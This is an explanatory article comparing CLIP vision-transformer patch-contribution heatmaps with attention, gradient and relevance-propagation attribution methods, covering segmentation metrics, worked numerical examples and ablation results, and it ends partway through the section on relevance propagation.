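# Locating objects with CLIP: patch-contribution heatmaps compared with attribution methods

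## CLIP, heatmaps and how they are scored

CLIP is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and developers have since used it to classify, segment and generate images. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show where in the image the match comes from. To find out, researchers divide the image into small squares, or patches, and colour each patch by its importance to the score, which produces a heatmap. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classes explanations of this sort as post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a trained model without changing it.

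Given a photo of a dog on grass and the text "an image of a dog", one method may colour the whole dog, another only the muzzle and ears, and another the dog and a strip of lawn. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, and if dogs in those photographs often stood on lawns, part of the score may come from the grass. The map that includes the lawn would then explain the score better than the map that covers only the dog, even though it outlines the dog less accurately and most people would like it less.

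### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding lie in the same space. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\left\langle\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|},\;\frac{M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}\right\rangle$$

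Here $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$. The formula divides each embedding by its length and takes the inner product of the two results, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For a fixed text, the text embedding defines a direction in the shared space, called the text direction, and the score rises as the image embedding points closer to that direction.

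CLIP learns from images paired with captions. In each batch, training raises the similarity between every image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. The captions don't include coordinates or outlines, so if CLIP can locate a dog in a photo, it learned to do so as a by-product of this training.

The same score also lets a user classify images with CLIP. The user lists some classes, puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}", encodes the resulting texts, and picks the class whose text has the highest similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training on labelled examples of those classes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the model, on ImageNet,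 a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest classified 70.22% of the images correctly, and the largest 77.95%.

### Inside the vision transformer

CLIP's image encoder comes in several designs. The heatmaps compared here require the vision transformer (ViT) version, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The ViT first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, the ViT adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and the sum is a patch token. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no part of the image. It starts out the same for every image, and the ViT's layers add information from the patches to it.

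All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Neither step overwrites the tokens. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

$Z^{l}$ holds all the tokens after layer $l$, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

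Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one over all the tokens, including the token itself. It then transforms every token with a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP processes each token separately, so information passes between parts of the image only through attention.

After the last layer the encoder discards the patch tokens. It takes the final state of the class token and multiplies it by a learned matrix, and the product is the image embedding. (Most versions also rescale the tokens at several points, a step called layer normalization, which the equations above leave out.)

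The class token's final state is a sum of everything that the layers added to it, so one can split the embedding into parts and measure what each part added directly. Patch-contribution heatmaps do this patch by patch. After a few layers of attention, however, the token at a given position also holds information from elsewhere in the image. A bright square on the dog's back therefore means that the token at that position mattered, but not necessarily that the pixels beneath it did.

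### Localization and faithfulness

Localization is how well a heatmap lines up with the object named in the text. Measuring it requires an outline of the object, but no knowledge of how the model works.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as a perturbation test, which removes image regions in the order the heatmap ranks them and tracks the model's accuracy.

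When a model relies on something other than the whole object, a faithful heatmap will not match the object's outline. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to misclassify the waterbirds that appear on land. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one CLIP model was right only 47.7% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. They identified the attention heads that respond mainly to location and replaced the direct contribution of each with its average over a dataset, which raised the figure to 72.9%. The background had evidently been affecting the model's score. A faithful map for such an image has to show some of that background, which reduces its overlap with the bird.

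A model may also need less than the whole object. If it can identify a dog from the muzzle alone, a faithful map could be a small spot on the muzzle. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) noted that the field had not settled whether a map should contain all of the object's pixels or only the sparse locations that decide the label. They observed that full coverage makes a better impression on people and is more useful for later tasks. They left the question open and aimed to do well on the accepted benchmarks, which included a segmentation test and perturbation tests.

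The opposite mismatch also occurs. A method that colours whatever stands out in a photo will often cover the object, even if it ignores the text.

### ImageNet-Segmentation and its protocol

The standard test of localization uses ImageNet-Segmentation, which Matthieu Guillaumin, Daniel Küttel and Vittorio Ferrari published in 2014. It contains 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories. Each image has a mask marking every pixel as foreground (the object) or background.

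Chefer and colleagues established how to use it to score transformer heatmaps, working with a ViT trained as an ordinary ImageNet classifier rather than with CLIP. Later work on CLIP kept the procedure but replaced the classifier's label with a text prompt containing the image's true class. The experimenter computes a heatmap for that prompt, enlarges it from the patch grid to the size of the image, and applies a threshold to separate foreground from background. The result is then compared with the mask. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies the same procedure and metrics to heatmaps from models built on BLIP, another vision-language system.

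Studies that follow this outline still differ in ways that affect the scores, most importantly in the threshold they use. Chefer and colleagues set it at each map's mean value, so it varies with the image. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) rescales its maps to run from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold of 0.5. Gandelsman and colleagues mention a threshold without giving its value, but their project page, also titled *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), describes it as fixed.

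Gandelsman and colleagues also add a step before the cut. They compute a heatmap for every ImageNet class, average these, and subtract the average from the map for the true class. This lowers the scores of patches that score highly for any text. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) instead draws each map for the class that the model predicts, which is not the class of the masked object when the model misclassifies the image.

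### The three metrics on a small grid

Studies report pixel accuracy, mean intersection over union (mIoU) and mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the dog photo is a 4 by 4 grid of patches, with the dog on 6 and grass on the other 10.

Pixel accuracy is the share of the image that the thresholded map labels correctly. It can be high even when the map misses most of the object. A map that marks only 2 of the dog's 6 patches and none of the 10 grass patches labels 12 of the 16 patches correctly, for a score of 75%.

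Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. It is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For the dog, the overlap is 2 patches and the total is 6, so the foreground IoU is 33%. For the grass, the overlap is 10 patches out of 14, or 71%. The table compares this map with three others.

| Patches marked as dog | Pixel accuracy | Foreground IoU | Background IoU | Mean of the two IoUs |
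|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dog patches | 75% | 33% | 71% | 52% |
| All 6 dog patches and 4 grass patches | 75% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| None | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 31% |
| All 16 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 19% |

Pixel accuracy cannot distinguish the map that marks a third of the dog from the map that marks the whole dog and some of the lawn. It also gives an empty map 62.5%, because most of the photo is grass.

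An mIoU score depends on what is averaged. The usual convention, given in the documentation of the computer vision library ChainerCV, is to compute the IoU of each class and then average over the classes. With only foreground and background, this is the last column of the table. Chefer and colleagues name mIoU in their account of the segmentation test but give no formula there, so it is reasonable to assume, but not certain, that their numbers follow this convention. The score also depends on whether IoU is computed for each image separately or for all images together. Suppose one image has a 10-patch object that the map finds exactly, and another has a 2-patch object but the map marks nothing. Averaging the foreground IoU image by image gives 50%, while adding up the areas across both images first gives 10 out of 12, or 83%.

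Some studies define mIoU differently. *Semantic Segmentation In-the-Wild Without Seeing Any Segmentation Examples* (2021), which also uses ImageNet-Segmentation, pairs each true segment with the predicted segment that overlaps it most. If the regions above and below a heatmap's threshold both counted as segments, then in a picture of a dog on grass, a heatmap that highlighted all of the grass and none of the dog would score 100% under that rule. Two papers' mIoU scores are comparable only if both papers computed them the same way, and Wan and colleagues list the lack of unified metrics among the difficulties that surveys of the field agree on.

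Pixel accuracy and IoU both depend on the threshold, sometimes strongly. Suppose a heatmap gives the dog's six patches scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and every grass patch a score of 0. A threshold at the grid's mean, about 0.22, marks all six dog patches and no grass, so both measures are perfect. A threshold of 0.5 marks only two dog patches, and pixel accuracy drops to 75% and foreground IoU to 33%. Maps with a few very bright patches suffer most from a high fixed threshold, even when they rank every part of the object above the background.

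Average precision does not depend on a threshold because it uses only the ranking of the patches. To compute it, we sort the patches from highest score to lowest. At each dog patch we record the precision, meaning the share of patches up to that point that belong to the dog, and then we average the recorded values. In the example the six dog patches come first, so every recorded precision is 1 and the average precision is 100%. If two grass patches moved up to third and fourth place, the recorded values would be 1, 1, 3/5, 4/6, 5/7 and 6/8, and the average would fall to 79%. Averaging over the test images gives mAP in its simplest form. Because only the ranking counts, mAP does not reflect how large the gaps between scores are, so a map with a crisp outline and a faint one can receive the same mAP.

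### Where researchers disagree

Gandelsman and colleagues report that direct patch contributions localize objects better than the attribution methods they tested, which score image regions using attention weights, gradients or propagated relevance. Bousselham and colleagues hold that a well-built gradient method does better than direct contributions, and report that their own, LeGrad, does. Direct contributions also leave out a patch's indirect effects on the output, which occur when the patch changes what later layers compute. Gandelsman and colleagues list this omission as a limitation. *Deep Integrated Explanations* questions the use of segmentation as a test, because a map that segments an object better does not necessarily explain the model better.

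## The case for direct patch contributions

Gandelsman and colleagues' main argument for the patch-contribution heatmap is that a vision transformer builds its image embedding by addition, so each patch's contribution is already a set of terms in the sum. They add up the terms that came from a patch and measure the total along the text direction. This doesn't require estimating how the score would respond to small changes inside the network, as gradient methods do. It also doesn't require a rule for passing importance back from layer to layer, which the designer of a relevance propagation method has to choose.

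Mapping direct patch contributions also takes little compute. The terms don't depend on the text, so the encoder processes the image once, and a map for any text then takes one inner product per patch. A gradient method needs another backward pass for every new text.

### From the residual stream to the heatmap

The derivation starts from the two updates that each layer makes. Taken together, they mean that the tokens after layer $l$ equal the tokens after layer $l-1$, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output. The same holds for layer $l-1$, and so on down to the first layer. If we follow this chain to the bottom, keep only the class token, and multiply by $P$, the learned matrix that produces the image embedding, we get

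$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and the subscript "cls" marks the class token. The embedding is the sum of the class token's starting value, everything the attention layers added to it, and everything the MLPs added to it, each multiplied by $P$. This step is exact because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, but it assumes that $P$ applies directly to the class token's final state. Most versions of CLIP apply a layer normalization first, which needs a correction described later.

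The attention part splits again, by head and by token. In layer $l$, head $h$ gives each token $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, which is the attention that the class token pays to it. Token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to $N$ are the patches. The head multiplies each token by a learned matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. After multiplication by $P$, a single term of that sum is

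$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer. This is again exact, but it takes the attention weights as given. A head's weights sum to one, so the weight on the dog's muzzle depends on what else is in the photo. The decomposition nevertheless credits the whole term to the muzzle.

Each image produces many of these terms. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the ViT-L-14 model and reports 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 256 patches. With the class token included, the model's 384 heads produce 98,688 terms for one image.

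To get one vector per patch, we add up its terms over all layers and heads:

$$c_{\text{token}}^{i}=\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

The method assumes that position $i$ refers to the same part of the image in every layer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that $i$ refers to a token at a component's input, not a patch of the original image, and that attention has mixed the tokens by the late layers.

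The brightness of patch $i$ for text $t$ is then the inner product $\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$, which is negative when the patch moved the embedding away from the text. CLIP is trained only to compare whole embeddings with texts, so one patch's part of an embedding may not mean anything by itself. Its contribution to the score can still be calculated, because the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products. A bright patch contributed a large share of the score for "dog", but CLIP wouldn't necessarily match it to "dog" if given the patch alone.

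Only the comparison with text is specific to CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a program that finds the terms automatically by tracing the computation back from the output and splitting every linear operation until it reaches a non-linear one. They applied it to several vision transformers that have no text encoder, and trained linear maps to project the resulting vectors into CLIP's space.

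### A worked example

Suppose an encoder has one layer with two heads, the photo has three patches (the dog's muzzle, its back, and some lawn), and all vectors have two entries. The text "dog" has the embedding (1, 0) and "grass" has (0, 1). To keep the numbers simple, let $P$ leave vectors unchanged.

Head 1 copies each token unchanged. Head 2 moves the second entry to the first position and sets the second to zero, so it turns grass into evidence for a dog. A real model might learn such a head if dogs in its training photos often stood on grass.

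| Token | Vector | Head 1 weight | Head 1 term | Head 2 weight | Head 2 term | Sum of terms | Along "dog" | Along "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0.5, 0) | 0.2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Muzzle | (2, 0) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0) | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Back | (1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lawn | (0, 2) | 0.3 | (0, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
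| Total | | 1 | (1.0, 0.7) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.7) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

In the heatmap for "dog", the muzzle scores 0.8, the back 0.2 and the lawn 0.4. The lawn is brighter than the dog's back because head 2 used it as evidence. The map correctly shows what the two heads added to the embedding, but it is a poor guide to where the dog is.

The embedding also includes the class token's starting value, (0.5, 0), and whatever the MLP added, say (0.4, 0). The full embedding is therefore (2.4, 0.7).

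### Contributions and final patch tokens

A simpler way to make a heatmap would be to multiply each patch token from the last layer by $P$ and compare the result with the text embedding. The encoder normally discards these tokens, but a user can easily keep them.

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this alternative on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around the objects. They counted how often the patch with the highest response to an object's name fell inside that object's box. With the ViT-B/16 model, this happened 19.9% of the time for the final patch tokens and 65.7% for the patch contributions from the last layer. With ViT-L/14, the figures were 14.0% and 68.9%. For the final patch tokens, the average response was slightly lower inside the box than outside it.

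The last layer's value vectors, which the heads extract from each patch before the class token's attention weights are applied, reached only 21.8% in ViT-B/16. Since the patch contributions differ from these vectors by the attention weights, the weights must account for most of the improvement.

A likely reason is that CLIP's training directly constrains only the class token. The heads' contributions to that token have to align with text, but the final patch tokens don't have to align with anything. Liu and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to the step in the last layer of ViT-B/16 that adds the attention output to the existing patch tokens. Before this step, the attention output at the patch positions pointed to the right object 48.9% of the time. After it, the figure fell to 19.2%. Evening out the MLP's output across the patches made little difference.

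This is good evidence that the terms in the sum carry information about location. It is less direct evidence for the heatmap, because Liu and colleagues tested the last four layers one at a time, whereas the heatmap adds all layers together. The last layer did best on both models, and in ViT-B/16 the fourth from last reached only 38.4%. The experiment compared contributions with other ways of reading patches, so it doesn't show how they compare with gradient methods.

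### Layer normalization

Layer normalization rescales a vector $x$ by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its own entries. Most versions of CLIP apply it to the class token just before the projection $P$. It is not a linear operation, so it would seem to break the sum. Gandelsman and colleagues rewrite it as a multiplication followed by a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}}\right]*x-\left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}}-\beta\right]$$

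The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. They run the image through the encoder, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treat both as fixed. The first bracket then becomes part of $P$. They divide the second bracket, a constant vector, equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$.

Every patch has the same number of terms, so every patch receives the same share of the constant. For a given text, this shifts the whole map by the same amount, so the ranking of the patches and the result of a threshold set at the map's mean don't change. A threshold at a fixed value could select different patches.

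The equal split is a choice, however. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, one could instead subtract each term's own mean from it and divide only $\beta$ equally. Both versions add up to the same embedding, but they generally produce different maps. The claim that the map simply shows what the model computed therefore needs a small qualification, because the map also depends on this choice.

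Fixing $\sigma$ is harmless when we divide up the embedding of one image, but it can cause errors when we use the terms to predict the effect of removing a patch, because $\sigma$ depends on all the patches.

The encoder also normalizes the tokens before each attention step, which only requires replacing $z_i^{l-1}$ with the normalized token in the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$.

### Subtracting the average heatmap

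In their segmentation test, Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap to remove what they call bias terms. One plausible source is the opening that all the prompts share, "An image of a".

Because the heatmap is linear in the text embedding, averaging the maps and averaging the texts come to the same thing. If $\bar t$ is the mean of the 1,000 class embeddings, the corrected brightness of patch $i$ is

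$$\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\,M_{\text{text}}(t)-\bar t\,\rangle$$

The corrected map is thus an ordinary patch-contribution heatmap along a different direction, from the average class to the class in question. For "dog", it shows how much each patch contributes to the difference between the "dog" score and the average class's score, rather than to the "dog" score itself. This makes sense for zero-shot classification, because subtracting the same average from every class's score doesn't change which class scores highest.

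The correction makes the map depend on a list of classes. If the only classes in the worked example were "dog" and "grass", $\bar t$ would be (0.5, 0.5), and the corrected map for "dog" would give the muzzle 0.4, the back 0.05 and the lawn −0.1. The lawn goes from fairly bright to negative although the image and the model are unchanged. The correction assumes that the listed classes are a fair sample of what the text might otherwise have named. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so the average is weighted towards dogs, and subtracting it removes some of what a map for "dog" would show.

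### What the heatmap leaves out of the sum

The heatmap shows only what the attention heads contribute from image patches. It leaves out the MLPs, the class token's starting value, and the terms in which the class token attends to itself. To justify leaving these out, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation: they replaced the components' direct effect with its average over the ImageNet validation set and measured how often CLIP still classified the images correctly. The starting value doesn't need this test because it is the same for every image.

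| Model | Unchanged | MLPs averaged | Class token's own term averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging both costs the two larger models less than two percentage points. The smallest model loses about three, nearly all of it because of the MLPs, so the heatmap has a somewhat weaker justification there. (ViT-B-16 does slightly better with both averaged than with the MLPs alone, a difference too small to mean much.)

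The intervention changes only the terms in the final sum, and later layers still receive the real output of every MLP. The result therefore means that the MLPs affect CLIP's output through later layers, not that CLIP would work without them. The heatmap doesn't separate out these indirect effects.

The omitted terms may still be large despite this result, because mean-ablation keeps a component's average and removes only the variation from image to image. In the worked example, the omitted terms supply 1.0 of the 2.4 along "dog". If they supplied 1.0 for every photo, replacing them with their average would change nothing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe the direct effects of the MLP layers as close to constant.

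Classification accuracy is also a coarse measure. An image can keep its correct label even when its score changes a good deal, and the label usually describes the main object in the photo. The ablations therefore support leaving these terms out of a map for the image's class, but give less support for leaving them out of a map for a small background object, which seldom decides the label.

The attention layers differ greatly in their direct effects. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, and found that accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four, when it collapsed. Balasubramanian and colleagues started from the last layer of a CLIP ViT-B-16, and accuracy soon fell to zero. Most of the other vision transformers they tested declined more slowly and reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers. These models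 had all been trained on ImageNet, whereas DINOv2, which behaved like CLIP, had not.

The last four layers of ViT-L-14 contain 64 of its 384 attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every other term with its average and reduced the output of each of these 64 heads to its components along 60 text directions. The model still classified 72.77% of the images correctly, compared with 75.25% when intact. Almost everything that distinguishes ImageNet classes therefore reaches the embedding through a sixth of the heads, and a heatmap that adds up attention terms includes all of those heads.

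### Maps for two texts and maps for single heads

Linearity lets us compare two texts patch by patch. In the worked example, subtracting the map for "grass" from the map for "dog" gives 0.8 for the muzzle, 0.1 for the back and −0.2 for the lawn. The lawn contributes to both scores but more to "grass". If CLIP had to choose between these two labels, the difference map would show which patches favoured each one.

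Gandelsman and colleagues present difference maps for several photographs, and the bright areas match what one text mentions and the other doesn't. They offer the maps as illustrations and don't measure how often this match occurs.

A per-head map measures the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ of a single head along a text direction, without summing over heads. In the worked example, head 1 gives a map for "dog" of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and head 2 gives 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The separate maps show that the muzzle and the lawn counted for different reasons, which is not visible in the combined map.

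Gandelsman and colleagues choose texts for each head with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions generated by ChatGPT, most of them general. It picks the description along which the head's output varies most from image to image, removes that component from the output, and repeats the process on what remains. For some heads, the chosen descriptions share a theme, such as shapes, colours, numbers of objects or places. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description for a ViT-L-14 head that responds to geography was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most along that direction were the ones showing the tower.

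A map of this kind can show when CLIP relies on the background, and the experiment with birds on the wrong backgrounds used the same head labels. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) use per-head maps to separate an object from its context. They measure how well each head's map overlaps with known object outlines, then use the result to decide how much of that head's contribution to count as object and how much as context.

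Both uses work best when a head has a single role. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many heads have no single recognizable role, and Kazmierczak and colleagues concede that assuming one role per head is a simplification. The combined heatmap doesn't need this assumption, because it adds the heads together without labelling them.

### In what sense the patches add up to the score

With the layer normalization fixed at its recorded values, the following holds exactly for any image and text:

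$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{1}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle+\langle c_{\text{token}}^{0},M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle+r\right)$$

The first sum is the heatmap before subtracting any average. The next term comes from the class token attending to itself, and the remainder $r$ contains the contributions of the class token's starting value and the MLPs. Kazmierczak and colleagues write the score in nearly the same form, with the same two parts in the remainder.

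In the worked example, the patch contributions add up to 1.4, the class token's own term is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.9, for a total of 2.4. The embedding (2.4, 0.7) has length 2.5 and the text embedding has length 1, so the similarity is 2.4/2.5 = 0.96.

Gandelsman and colleagues sometimes state the relation more strongly. In the paper, they write that the embedding equals the sum of $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ over all tokens and call this an identity, but the sum omits $r$. Their project page equates the embedding with the patches' contributions through the last few attention layers, which also omits the class token's own term and the early layers. Given the ablations, both equations can be defended as approximations, up to a roughly constant amount for each text. The heatmap then explains most of why one image scores higher than another for "dog", but not how high the scores are overall.

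Dividing a map by the length of the image embedding doesn't change its pattern, since every patch is divided by the same number. But comparing the brightness of patches in two photos requires dividing each map by the length of its own image's embedding.

Removing a patch's term from the sum also changes the embedding's length, so the similarity may not fall by the amount the patch contributed. The muzzle contributes 0.8 of the 2.4, or 0.32 of the similarity of 0.96. Without its term, the embedding is (1.6, 0.7), which is shorter and less dog-like. Its similarity to "dog" is 0.92, whereas subtracting 0.32 from 0.96 would give 0.64. Covering the muzzle in the photo would give yet another number, because the attention weights and the other tokens would change too.

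## The case for attention and gradient attribution

The case for attribution methods is that a heatmap should include the indirect effects of covering a patch, such as changes in the attention weights and the other tokens.

The ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues give this argument some support. Replacing the direct effects of the early attention layers with their averages reduced CLIP's accuracy only slightly, which suggests that these layers affect the output mainly through later layers. A patch-contribution heatmap shows only the last step, from a token to the class token.

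Attribution methods can include the earlier steps either by tracing importance through the layers or by measuring sensitivity with a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when some quantity inside the network changes slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the score to that quantity through every layer in between, so the gradient includes indirect effects. However, a gradient describes only the effects of small changes, not large ones such as covering a muzzle.

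### Raw attention

The simplest attribution map shows how much attention the class token pays to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the $H$ heads:

$$E_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_i^{L,h}$$

In the worked example with two heads and three patches, this gives the muzzle 0.25, the back 0.1 and the lawn 0.25. The muzzle and the lawn get the same value, although they contributed very different things.

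An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the class token with a key vector from each token. It then uses the weights to combine the tokens' value vectors, but raw attention leaves these vectors out. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a 2026 review of heatmap methods, notes that a token can therefore receive high attention without being important for the final class. Raw attention also leaves out the text, the earlier layers, and differences in importance between heads.

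### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to bring in the earlier layers. They treat each attention weight as the share of a token's content that comes from another token. Each token also keeps its old content in the residual stream, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result, which makes every row sum to one again:

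$$\hat A^{l}=\tfrac12A^{l}+\tfrac12I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}$$

$A^{l}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads. Row $i$ contains token $i$'s attention weights over all tokens. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final product.

Take an encoder with two layers and only three tokens: the class token, the muzzle and the lawn.

| Layer and token paying attention | To class token | To muzzle | To lawn |
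|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, muzzle | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, lawn | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

After adding the identity and halving, the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The lawn's column in layer 1 is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes rollout as a sum over paths, and for the lawn there are three, one through each token:

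$$0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.2+0.1\times0.9=0.27$$

The same calculation gives the muzzle 0.37. In raw attention the muzzle had three times the lawn's score (0.6 against 0.2). Rollout brings the two scores closer together, mostly because the class token had already taken in both patches equally in layer 1, and partly because some of what it took from the muzzle position in layer 2 came from the lawn. Tracing the computation is meant to make this kind of correction.

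For a given image, rollout produces the same map whether the text is "dog", "grass" or "submarine". CLIP's image encoder computes every attention weight from the image alone, and the text enters only in the final inner product, which rollout doesn't use. Chefer and colleagues likewise note that rollout gives the same map for every target class.

Rollout also ignores the MLPs and the value vectors, and it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. If one head raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, their contributions cancel in the model but add up in the map. Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, but the vectors that a layer adds may be much shorter or longer than the tokens they are added to.

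Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and ranked the words by how much this changed the prediction. The average rank correlation with this ordering was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. They warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

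More recent evidence from images is also mixed. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) argue that a method should use the parts of a model that route information, as rollout does, even though the model never multiplies its attention matrices. On images of semiconductor wafers, rollout applied to a small ViT did better in a perturbation test than Grad-CAM applied to three other networks. The order reversed when they blurred the removed regions instead of setting them to zero, and a method that masks random parts of the image did better than both in the original test.

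### Grad-CAM on tokens and on heads

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method for convolutional networks, which process images with layers of small filters. The method weights the features in the last convolutional layer using the gradient of a target score with respect to those features. The target can be a class or a whole caption, so the heatmap depends on what the user asks for. A vision transformer has no convolutional layer, so researchers have chosen different substitutes.

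Bousselham and colleagues use the tokens after some layer $l$. With $s$ as the score, $d$ as the length of a token, and $(x)^+$ meaning that negative values become zero, their version is

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=0}^{N}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i^{l}},\qquad E_i=\left(\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_k\,z_{i,k}^{l}\right)^{+}$$

Averaging the gradient over tokens gives one weight per feature, and a patch is bright if its token has large values in the features with high weights. The map therefore reflects both what each token contains and which features matter for the text. However, it uses only one layer and treats each feature as equally important at every position.

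The choice of layer is critical. Chefer and colleagues point out that after the last layer only the class token reaches the output, so the gradient for every patch token is zero. If we hold the layer-normalization scale fixed, the averaged gradient then points along $P^{\top}M_{\text{text}}(t)$, and Grad-CAM reduces to comparing each final patch token with the text, the method that did badly in Liu and colleagues' test. Bousselham and colleagues used layer 8 of ViT-B/16, which worked best in their trials.

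Chefer and colleagues instead apply Grad-CAM to the attention maps of the last layer. Bousselham and colleagues test a version of this, which they call AttentionCAM. AttentionCAM averages the gradient over each head's attention matrix, multiplies the head's map by that average, and adds up the weighted maps. The text therefore affects each head's weight but not its map.

### Relevance propagation

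Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns one unit of relevance to the chosen score and passes it back through the network to the input. At every step, each output divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For input $x_j$, connected to output $i$ by the weight $w_{ji}$, the rule is

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_j^{+}w_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}^{+}w_{j'i}^{+}}\,R_i$$

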